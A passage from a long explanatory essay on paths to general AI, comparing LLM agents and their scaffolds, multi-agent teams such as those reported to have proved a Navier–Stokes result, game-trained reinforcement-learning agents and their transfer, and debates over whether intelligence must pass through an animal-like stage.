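| Chat window | The two remaining products | The customer's choice |
| Episodic memory | The choice | A new record for next time |

Ordinary code moves the text from row to row. The LLM appears three times, and each time its only input is what working memory puts in its prompt. If the third row returned another customer's boots, the later steps would probably repeat the mistake. The assistant can add to its customer records, but it can't change the catalogue or its own code. Sumers and colleagues considered it much riskier to let an agent rewrite its code, because this can easily introduce bugs.

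*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as having become the standard reference for agent memory, but finds a gap in it. CoALA separates facts from experiences without giving them different rules for updating. For example, the price of a boot should stay in memory until a new price replaces it, whereas a customer's passing complaint should fade unless it comes up again.

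The systems of 2022 and 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. Developers train current models to call tools themselves, so few systems need a separate router, and the leading models accept images directly. The loop is still used, often in a simpler form. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites the deliberately minimal Mini-SWE-Agent. With a strong model, this agent solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

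### Teams of agents and the Navier–Stokes proof

Developers can also run many loops at once and let the agents exchange messages, which helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams with single agents on equal computing budgets. The teams did 57% to 81% better on financial analysis but 2% to 15% worse on SWE-bench Verified, where single agents were already doing well.

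A team that shares its work can also make better use of a large number of model calls than separate attempts can. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system that writes software and proves it correct, compared giving one copy of the system more calls with starting a second, independent copy. For a team that divided a proof into smaller goals, giving one copy more calls remained the better choice up to about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a second copy became the better choice at about 22 calls.

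OpenAI used a far larger team on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving three-dimensional fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that the equations can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI launched groups of agents on September 1, 2026, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Its coding agent, Codex, collected the most useful ideas from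 each group and passed them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in the proof language Lean.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the integration route. The agents were not raised in a simulated world, and they could draw on everything mathematicians had published, including recent work on the problem by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that Scientific American describes. Yet the proof was new, and Silver and Sutton had said that human data could not supply new proofs. The result doesn't refute them, because the model may have learned much of its mathematical skill through RL on problems with checkable answers, which they would count as experience.

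There is some dispute over credit. OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would have needed about 41 years to write all 130 billion. Using a team saved a great deal of time, even if the agents gained nothing from each other's ideas. Executives put the bill in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

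The model mattered too. OpenAI used an unreleased one that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to an improved version partway through. It doesn't report trying the same team of agents with an older model, or a single agent with the new one, so it is unclear how much the model and the team each contributed to the proof.

### How much comes from the model

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and retries. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds and ran the agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in the agents' success, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

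Both scaffolds in that experiment were simple loops, whereas the models differed a lot. GPT-4o, for instance, was more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. More varied scaffolds would probably have made a bigger difference.

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed public leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified for models that had run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that had run at least two models. Models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14%, and pairings of the two for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. These figures don't establish causation, because teams choose models and scaffolds together. The SWE-bench estimate is also based on only 35 runs, and the scaffolds' share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

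Scaffolds look more important in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), which uses the same leaderboard. The best and worst scaffolds for a given model were typically 15.6 percentage points apart, while the best and worst models for a given scaffold were typically 12 points apart. Part of the disagreement arises because variance squares the spread. In Bulut's estimates, the typical spread among scaffolds is about 41% as large as the spread among models, but the variance is only about 17% as large, which makes the scaffold's contribution look much smaller.

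Both analyses compare one scaffold with another, but neither measures how a model performs without a scaffold, when it can't open a file or run a test. The 14% share for scaffolds therefore doesn't mean that integration provides only 14% of an agent's ability.

Theory also gives a reason to expect scaffolds to help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to perform every step of a procedure without being able to represent the whole. In a search with many dead ends, for example, the scaffold can track which branches have failed and prompt the model only for the next step.

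On software repair, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found a similar pattern with Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, outscored Mini-SWE-Agent by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max, but by only 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max.

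Stronger models may gain more from a scaffold on harder and more open-ended tasks. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, in which switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable model gained the most at the harder level. The paper also describes a comparison by Hu and colleagues, in which stronger models gained less from a scaffold when fixing reported bugs but more when doing open-ended software work. The Navier–Stokes effort is more like open-ended work than bug fixing, so its elaborate organisation may well have mattered.

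### From modules to single networks

Sutton, who doubts simulation, also supplied one of the main arguments against this route. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that use growing computing power, such as search and learning, eventually beat systems built around researchers' own ideas about a problem. A hand-designed planner or memory system is a researcher's guess about how to divide up thinking. If the guess is wrong, the module may hold back a model that could have learned something better.

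Some recent results fit this argument. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares scaffolds for machine-learning engineering. MLEvolve, which organises the work as a tree search, helped weaker models, but with stronger models a plain coding loop matched or beat it. The paper's explanation is that developers now train models with rewards for planning, running and debugging code over many turns, so the models learn much of what a scaffold used to provide.

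A complicated scaffold may also limit a strong model. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 raised Mini-SWE-Agent's success rate by 11.5 points. The same change raised the success rate of Claude Code, a more structured scaffold, by only 6.1 points.

The bitter lesson is much less of a problem for modules that supply information or carry out actions. Training cannot put tomorrow's exchange rate into a network's weights, and a calculator will probably continue to multiply large numbers with less computation than a network. Modules that do part of the reasoning, such as planners, critics and routers, are most at risk of being replaced by more capable models.

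Vision has already moved into the central network. In 2023, most language agents still used a separate model to turn images into text, but Sumers and colleagues noted that newer ones could reason over images directly. Google trained its Gemini models on text, images, audio and video together from the start, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network for text, images and sound. This avoids the loss of detail in Socratic Models but loses some of the convenience of modules. Jurassic-X's developers could add a module and retrain only the router, while changing a single network can affect everything it does.

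"Modular" therefore describes this route less well than it did when Cannell wrote about it in 2022. Many leading systems now consist of one large network running in a fairly simple loop, with tools and stored notes. Even OpenAI's 10,000 agents all ran on the same model, so they were more like colleagues with the same education than specialized regions of a brain.

### Spiegel's objection

*AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, challenges the claim that developers can add what text lacks. Spiegel thinks a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, which he says requires an understanding of the physical world beyond what people can put into words. He argues that joining networks for language, vision and action will not produce that understanding.

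Researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. Many people took this as evidence that predicting text can teach a network about the world the text describes. Spiegel replies that no description fully determines a physical scene the way a list of Othello moves determines the board. Later work also found that the network relied partly on rules that don't hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if the move to it had not appeared before the move to another particular square.

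Spiegel suspects that LLMs handle meaning in a similar way. People know that a fridge can't fit in an apple because they know how big both are. A network could instead learn a very large number of rules about which words go together, and give the right answer without any information about size.

Spiegel thinks adding vision would not fix this. Developers usually convert each kind of data into vectors in a shared space, but one picture can have many correct captions, and many movements can carry out one instruction. The shared vectors leave out details, and separate decoders have to fill them in when they produce text or images. He therefore doubts that the system forms a single coherent concept of, say, an apple.

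He also uses the argument from culture to support the opposite conclusion. People spent hundreds of thousands of years inventing and refining their concepts. LLMs train only on the results, so they may learn existing concepts without learning how to form new ones.

The move to single networks addresses part of this criticism. Spiegel himself suggests using one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for words and movements. Developers can work towards this design from an existing LLM, so his objection to joining separate networks doesn't rule out the integration route. He also accepts that some built-in structure is useful. The attention mechanism in transformers, for example, began as a human assumption about how distant words relate to each other.

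The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against his account of LLMs as large collections of rules about symbols. Rules that only summarised existing texts would be unlikely to produce a new proof that a computer could check. But a proof, like a game of Othello, can be written out completely, so the result doesn't show that the model could sweep a floor.

Other evidence is more favourable to Spiegel. The models that Lee and colleagues tested in Minecraft were better at choosing materials than at placing them, as one would expect of systems that handle words better than space. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of runs scientific agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and that in only 26% they revised their conclusions after a result contradicted them. An agent that ignores its own observations will struggle to form new concepts from them. All of these models are at least a year old,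 though, and newer ones may do better.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, take a milder view. They think LLMs could provide a foundation for embodied agents, much like the expectations newborns inherit, but would be only one component. They cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten could move a carousel while another was carried along. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten that controlled its movement developed normal vision. This suggests that simply adding video to an LLM's training may not be enough, although the finding may not apply to neural networks.

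Developers taking the integration route can go beyond video and train a model on the results of its own actions. A fair test would measure how much practice a model already trained on text and images needs to untie a knot, compared with an agent that starts from scratch. If the pretrained model needed much less, the knowledge in human text would be useful even for the physical skills that Spiegel says text can't describe. If both needed about the same amount, starting with language would have saved little of the work that matters most to him.

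## What agents trained in games have learned, and how far it transfers

Supporters of the simulation route expect an agent that has practised in enough varied worlds to become generally capable. Researchers can test this by measuring transfer, which is how much of a trained agent's skill carries over to a new setting. The difficulty depends on what changes. A new level changes the layout but keeps the rules and controls, while a new game can change everything. A robot has to act in the physical world, and a task such as arithmetic involves no world to move around in. So far, agents without an LLM at their core transfer well to new levels and partly to new games. There is a little evidence of transfer from games to robots, and almost none of transfer to abstract or linguistic tasks.

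### Experts at a single game

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. The same method learned many games, but the researchers trained a new network for each one, so nothing DQN learned in one game could help it in another.

In 2019, AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a much harder game in which players command armies in real time and can't see most of the map. It first imitated recorded human games, then trained against a league of other versions of itself. It ended up ranked above 99.8% of human players, but StarCraft II is the only game it can play.

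DreamerV3 reused the same training settings on more than 150 tasks, but it still learned a separate world model and policy for each one (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*). The simulation route needs more than this, because its agents have to carry what they know from one world to the next.

Early agents could fail even when their own game changed slightly. Kansky, Tom Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C, then a leading RL algorithm, on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. They then altered the game and gave A3C no further training. Their own system, the Schema Network, learns which objects affect which others and uses this to plan. These were the average scores:

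| Change to the game | A3C | Schema Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear somewhere else | 6.83 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. A3C had apparently learned which moves to make for one screen layout without learning that the paddle controls the ball.

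The comparison is somewhat unfair to A3C. It trained for only 200,000 frames, while Atari researchers often used 200 million. Kansky and colleagues also give no score for it on the normal game, so the size of the drop is unknown. The Schema Network also received a ready-made list of objects and their positions. When A3C got similar information, its score with the higher paddle rose to 11.10. But short training can't be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which agents also failed after fairly small changes, made using the alternative modes built into Atari games.

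### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

An agent that always trains in the same world can memorise it, so DeepMind built XLand, a simulator that keeps generating new ones. Each world is a 3D space with ramps, platforms and coloured objects, and an agent may share it with other players. Each goal combines simple relations. An agent might earn reward while a purple cube is near a yellow sphere, or while it can see an opponent who can't see it. The training program chooses tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.

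In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind reported training agents on 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, without recordings of human play. Each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks. These agents earned at least some reward on nearly every generated task held out of training, and the few exceptions were tasks that people couldn't do either. When the agents had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until they reached a rewarding arrangement.

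Earning some reward is a low bar, but the agents' earlier training also helped them learn new games. With about 30 minutes of extra training, on hardware that runs many copies of the game at once, they improved on several difficult new games, while agents that started from scratch made little or no progress in the same time.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, went further by learning new tasks without any change to its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in a new version of XLand, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, a black cube and a yellow pyramid might vanish and leave a white sphere. The simulator can hide these rules from the agent.

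AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA's memory doesn't. Training maximises the expected total reward over all K attempts:

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K]

An agent with this objective should be willing to experiment in its first attempts. Suppose that only one of four pairs of objects produces the sphere it needs, and that each attempt allows time to test one pair. Over eight attempts, an agent that guesses at random each time will succeed twice on average, while one that remembers its failures and repeats its first success will succeed 6.5 times.

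On 30 hand-designed tasks it had not trained on, AdA improved between attempts about as quickly as human players. This is the best evidence so far for Cannell's idea that a general ability to learn can develop in simulation, because training had made AdA learn faster as well as play better. But the tests used the same simulator as the training, with the same physics, controls and kinds of object. The result shows very good transfer to new tasks in a familiar world, but not how AdA would perform in a different one such as Minecraft.

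Minecraft also tests transfer to new levels, because every episode starts in a newly generated world. All the DreamerV3 agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Experienced people need about 20 minutes to find one. DreamerV3 also played an easier version than VPT did, with blocks that break faster and items that take one action to craft. Even so, DreamerV3, XLand and AdA are the clearest demonstrations of what agents can learn from their own experience alone.

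### How VPT works out which keys a player pressed

VPT, which Cannell thought was getting close to animal-like intelligence, could learn from web videos only because a separate network had first labelled them with the players' actions. Researchers call a network of this kind an inverse dynamics model. It and VPT both estimate actions, but from different frames:

Inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

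VPT: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at time t, the o's are frames and T is the end of the clip. The inverse dynamics model has the easier task because its input includes frames from after the action. When a player stands at a fork in a path, predicting which way they will turn takes some understanding of their plans. If the scenery slides to the right in the next few frames, the player has clearly turned left. A fairly small set of recordings is therefore enough to train the labelling network, which can then label far more video than anyone could afford to record.

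In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much the future frames help. They trained an inverse dynamics model on many games and tested it on six. Without any frames from after the action, the model identified 39% of keypresses correctly, and its predictions of sideways mouse movement had a correlation of only 0.11 with the real movements. Adding frames from the next tenth of a second raised these figures to 73% and 0.80. Baker and colleagues reported that VPT's inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of keypresses in Minecraft.

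After training only on the labelled videos, VPT could chop down trees and make a crafting table in worlds it had never seen. It also learned pillar jumping, which is climbing by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath. This is real transfer to new levels, but VPT copied the trick from people rather than discovering it. An animal-like learner would have to discover at least some of its skills, and Baker and colleagues' agent made almost no progress when it had to do so without the videos.

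### Practising in an imagined Minecraft

Dreamer 4 also starts from human play, but it can improve on what it has copied. Its world model, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned from 2,541 hours of VPT's contractor recordings, a small fraction of the video that VPT used. One part of the model compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the player's actions.

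The developers then added outputs that copy the players' actions and predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as collecting logs or making a pickaxe. In the last stage, the agent practises inside the world model. It starts from a recorded moment, chooses actions and sees the frames the model predicts. For each step, the training algorithm compares the estimated return R with the value v that the agent expected:

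A = R − v

The algorithm makes actions more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. It uses only the sign of A, so tasks with large returns don't outweigh the others. A penalty also keeps the agent close to human behaviour, which presumably keeps it in situations the world model can predict.

Dreamer 4's developers tested its world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. The earlier model often generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model predicts 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft runs, but it bases each prediction on only the last 9.6 seconds. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason, and a house that has been out of sight for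 a minute may well look different when the player turns back to it.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, which it had never entered during training. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. A version of VPT trained only by behaviour cloning made sticks 53% of the time and mostly got no further. Practising in the imagined game made Dreamer 4 more reliable than cloning did, and it helped most with the hardest items.

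People still supplied most of the plan. During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of subtasks that ended with the diamond. Its success shows that it can carry out a long series of steps, but is weaker evidence that it could have worked out those steps itself.

The developers also trained an agent from Gemma 3, Google's open model for text and images, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Even when both agents learned only by copying people, the world model was a better starting point than Gemma 3. Learning to predict the game was therefore better preparation for acting in Minecraft than much more training on text and images. But the world model had the advantage of learning from all the recordings, while the Gemma agent trained only on the parts that showed the relevant tasks.

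Dreamer 4's world model needed little labelled play to learn the effects of actions. It trained on all 2,541 hours of video but had the recorded actions for only 100 of them. It predicted the effects of actions almost as well as a model with every action, getting 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. In a second experiment, the model had actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It still got 76% to 80% of the benefit in the game's lava-filled underworld and its final region, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. World models might therefore learn a great deal from ordinary web videos, but all these experiments were in Minecraft.

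### NitroGen and the 52%

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to a different game. Its labelled examples of play came from videos that some players post with a picture of a gamepad in the corner, on which the buttons light up as they press them. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such video and wrote software that found the gamepad and read its buttons correctly in 96% of frames. They discarded stretches in which players did little, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, and hid the gamepad so that the agent couldn't read the button presses from it.

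NitroGen learned by behaviour cloning. It takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. Giving it more than one past frame didn't help, probably because the next action is obvious in the test tasks. NitroGen can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, and its developers compare it to fast, reactive thinking.

To measure transfer, the researchers held one game out of the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then trained it further on the held-out game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on that game, using the same data and amount of computation. The headline figure of 52% is NitroGen's relative improvement over this second network. For example, if the network trained from scratch completed 40% of the tasks, NitroGen would complete about 61%.

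NitroGen had therefore already trained on 30 hours of the game when it was tested. The 52% improvement was also the best result from several comparisons, and it was for combat tasks in one 3D action role-playing game. In the same game, navigation improved by 25%, and tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics improved by only 5%. When the developers varied the amount of training data, the average improvement was 25% in this game and 10% in a second game, viewed from above at an angle. Action role-playing games made up 35% of the original training hours, so that data included many games similar to the first one.

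This pattern suggests that NitroGen learned habits that many games share, such as steering a character and dodging attacks, but had to learn what was peculiar to a new game almost from scratch. Those habits are useful, but someone hoping for general intelligence would want the largest gains to be in understanding unfamiliar rules.

Luo and colleagues describe a larger 2026 study with similar results. It compared 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of worlds. Training on more varied worlds improved performance in related worlds but helped little in distant ones. Early in training, the models learned to handle the controls, which helped them in almost every world. Later training taught them about particular worlds, and those gains mostly carried over only to similar ones. The models had already been through earlier training, so the study doesn't test the simulation route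 on its own. It is still evidence against the idea that more variety steadily produces more generality, at least over the range the researchers tried.

Results from late 2026 are more encouraging about training agents in artificial worlds. In *Player-1* (2026), Luo and colleagues report that copying recorded play barely improved an agent's success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks, from 9.2% to 10.5%. Reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic environments then raised it to 38.3%. They also tested the agent in *Watch Dogs 2*, a commercial game set in a city, without training it on that game. The agent walked through the streets, got into a car and drove off, but this demonstration doesn't show how often it would succeed.

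Player-1's two models are the same sizes as LLMs that Alibaba publishes, so they probably started as models trained on human text. Another recent system, in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), builds on language models, and its developers tested it on maps from the shooter ViZDoom without further training. Much of the newest evidence that practice in games transfers therefore comes from systems that combine such practice with language models. NitroGen has no language model, but it learned from people who already knew how to play. Neither kind of system can show how general an agent would become from experience alone.

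### From games to robots

Recording people at a computer takes much less effort than recording robots. Choi and colleagues had 14 people record 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. They compare this with DROID, a robot dataset of similar size that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect. Training a model on desktop play could therefore save a lot of work, if it prepares the model to control a robot.

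They tested this with a small vision-language model, which does contain a language model. Every version in the comparison started from the same one, however, so the differences come from the training in games. Each version then learned the robot tasks from demonstrations. These were the success rates:

| Training in games | LIBERO, simulated arm | Meta-World, simulated arm | CANVAS, simulated navigation | Real arm |
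| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.8% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 70% |
| 259 hours of recorded play | 96.6% | 25.0% | 75.3% | 80% |
| The same, plus over 1,000 hours of labelled YouTube play | 92.2% | 24.8% | 83.3% | 80% |

The improvement on LIBERO came mainly from its long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. The other tasks left little room for improvement. Practice in games may therefore have taught the model to keep a sequence of actions going. Adding YouTube play improved navigation but made the model worse at LIBERO, so no single version scored best on both. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, which guessed keypresses can't provide.

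Only the last column involves a physical robot, which had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. Each version tried 30 times, so the difference between 70% and 80% is three successful attempts, which could easily be luck. The simulated tests give better evidence that skills can transfer from games to robot control, but they leave out much of what makes real robots difficult.

Transfer to the physical world works much better when the simulation is a copy of the task. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained Swift, a racing drone, mostly in simulation. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers knew which drone and course to simulate, and used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Swift needed only an accurate enough simulation of one kind of race, not general competence. Swift's success answers part of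 Brooks's complaint that simulations leave out the difficult details, but the method doesn't help an agent that has to cope with situations its makers never simulated.

### Language and abstract problems

Cannell expects simulated agents to learn language after becoming competent in a world. None of the agents above has learned language this way. XLand's agents read goals written in a small code with a fixed set of relations and objects. They could respond to new combinations of these, but couldn't ask a question or explain what they were doing. Dreamer 4 receives a label for each task. NitroGen receives no goal and does whatever a player would probably do next.

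AdA comes closest to abstract thought. To discover a hidden rule, it has to try something, remember the result and then try a different test. But the rules always concern what happens when objects touch, and the objective directly rewards this kind of testing. AlphaProof trained on mathematics itself, so it didn't transfer anything from a simulated world, though Silver and Sutton might reasonably cite it as an agent that learned abstract reasoning from experience.

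Many developers who want a game-playing agent to understand instructions now give it a language model, as DeepMind did with SIMA 2. This produces a useful agent sooner but makes Cannell's prediction harder to test. A direct test would use the same limited supply of text to teach reading to an agent like AdA and to an untrained network of the same design. If training in a simulated world prepares an agent for language, the one trained in XLand should need noticeably less text. DeepMind's published tests of XLand and AdA measured success on further tasks in the simulator.

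## Whether general intelligence must pass through an animal-like stage

None of the agents trained in games has gone on to learn language the way a child does. The simulation route could still be the right one, though, if nothing can reach general intelligence without first being something like an animal. Cannell wrote only that this route probably leads through animal-like intelligence. Stronger versions of the idea tend to combine three claims:

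- The historical claim: in evolution, animal-like competence came before language and abstract thought.
- The engineering claim: animal-like competence is the easiest first step for people building AI.
- The necessity claim: human-level intelligence can't exist without it.

The historical claim is true, as Brooks's dates show, but it doesn't establish the other two. Every one of our ancestors had to survive long enough to reproduce, so evolution could not have produced algebra before the ability to find food, even if algebra were the simpler ability. Engineers supply their systems with electricity, so an AI can be helpless in the physical world and still improve every year.

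One ability can come before another without being necessary for it. Speech came long before writing, yet people born deaf can learn to read and write without first learning to speak.

A weaker version of the necessity claim holds for LLMs. They learn from text written by people who all had bodies and childhoods, so every LLM has an animal-like stage somewhere in its history. But that text already exists, so this version of the claim gives developers no reason to put an AI through such a stage.

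### Squirrels, cats and small children

In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued for starting with animals. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton argues that animals learn by predicting what will happen next and by trying things and seeing what follows. They almost never get examples of the correct action. Nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes, for instance. LLMs learn mainly from examples of what people wrote, so Sutton concludes that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens.

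Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this copying a small addition to trial and error. The addition may well have been small for evolution, but its effects were enormous, since people can make semiconductors and squirrels can't. Someone trying to build a system with human abilities has good reason to care about those effects.

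Sutton's position is also weaker than the claim that general intelligence must pass through an animal-like stage. When Patel asked why developers shouldn't start with an LLM and add learning from experience, Sutton said that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad. His objection was a prediction about engineering, based on his claim that researchers who started this way had always become locked into human knowledge and lost to methods that scaled better. He also distinguished mathematics, where a proof only works out the consequences of assumptions, from the physical world, which has to be learned, so an LLM that proves theorems doesn't refute him.

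Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, prefers cats. He said in 2024 that the best AI systems were less intelligent than a house cat, which has a model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to plan. He also compared LLMs with four-year-olds, using a rough calculation of how much data each had received:

Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

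LLM: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bytes

On these figures the child has received about 50 times as much data. But the calculation counts bytes, and much of what the eye sends is repetition, because a room looks almost the same from one moment to the next. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn to talk and reason. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so LeCun could still be right that intelligence needs some contact with the world, but his calculation doesn't show how much.

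LeCun also helped propose an "embodied Turing test", in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, by Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023). In Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both, while in the embodied version researchers compare an artificial animal with a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump between trees. Zador and colleagues wanted such systems to cope with new situations and to use little energy, as animals do. They expected the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as adapting quickly and generalising from a few observations, to be present already in the circuits that animals use to sense and move.

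This would be a good way to measure progress on the simulation route, because researchers could begin with simple animals and work up. But it can't settle whether an animal-like stage is necessary, because a system could fail to build a dam and still be an excellent lawyer.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the comparison with animals misleads people about LLMs. In "Animals vs Ghosts", an October 2025 post that lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that today's leading LLM research is "summoning ghosts" instead of building animals. These ghosts are imperfect copies of humanity, distilled from its documents. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds.

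He defended the idea later that month in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. His main example was a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. A developer who trains an agent from scratch therefore isn't really copying how animals came about. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution. Karpathy calls training on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives later learning a starting point.

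Patel objected that the genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, whereas an LLM's training supplies knowledge. Karpathy thought that an LLM absorbs knowledge in training but also develops general ways of solving problems. He thought the knowledge may even hold it back in unfamiliar situations, and he would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

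The zebra example fits poorly with Cannell's view that one general learner acquires nearly every skill, and better with Byrnes's expectation that the brain has inherited parts. Human infants take about a year to walk, so the example is weaker evidence about people.

Karpathy's experience counts against the engineering claim. OpenAI spent its early years training agents on games, which he now considers a "misstep". He worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but an agent pressing keys at random earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now start with an LLM when they train agents to use computers. VPT also needed human examples first. DreamerV3 shows that agents can learn from scratch, but this has rarely been the easy way to begin.

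Karpathy's November post *The space of minds* explains why he expects LLMs, which he calls ghosts, to have unusual weaknesses. An animal faces many kinds of problem, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution favours broad competence. LLMs face no such threat. Developers reward them for imitating text, solving the problems used in training and pleasing users, so a model can be superb at one task and fail at an easy one, such as counting the letters in a word. This leaves open whether LLMs could become generally intelligent, but it suggests that their abilities might arrive in a very different order from an animal's.

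### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this odd ordering long before LLMs. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for only a small part of that time. The brain performs the older skills so well that people don't notice how much work they involve.

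Brooks used the same history to argue that researchers should start with perception and movement. But if the age of an ability shows how hard it is to build, animal-like competence is the hardest part of the project and a strange choice for an easy first step. Brooks could answer that the later steps depend on it, but the dates don't support the claim that this stage is necessary.

A lack of data probably explains part of the paradox too. People have written trillions of words, but hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers while they tie a shoelace. If missing data is the main problem, the gap should narrow as companies collect more recordings of physical work, regardless of how hard those skills were to evolve.

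### LLMs in an animal laboratory

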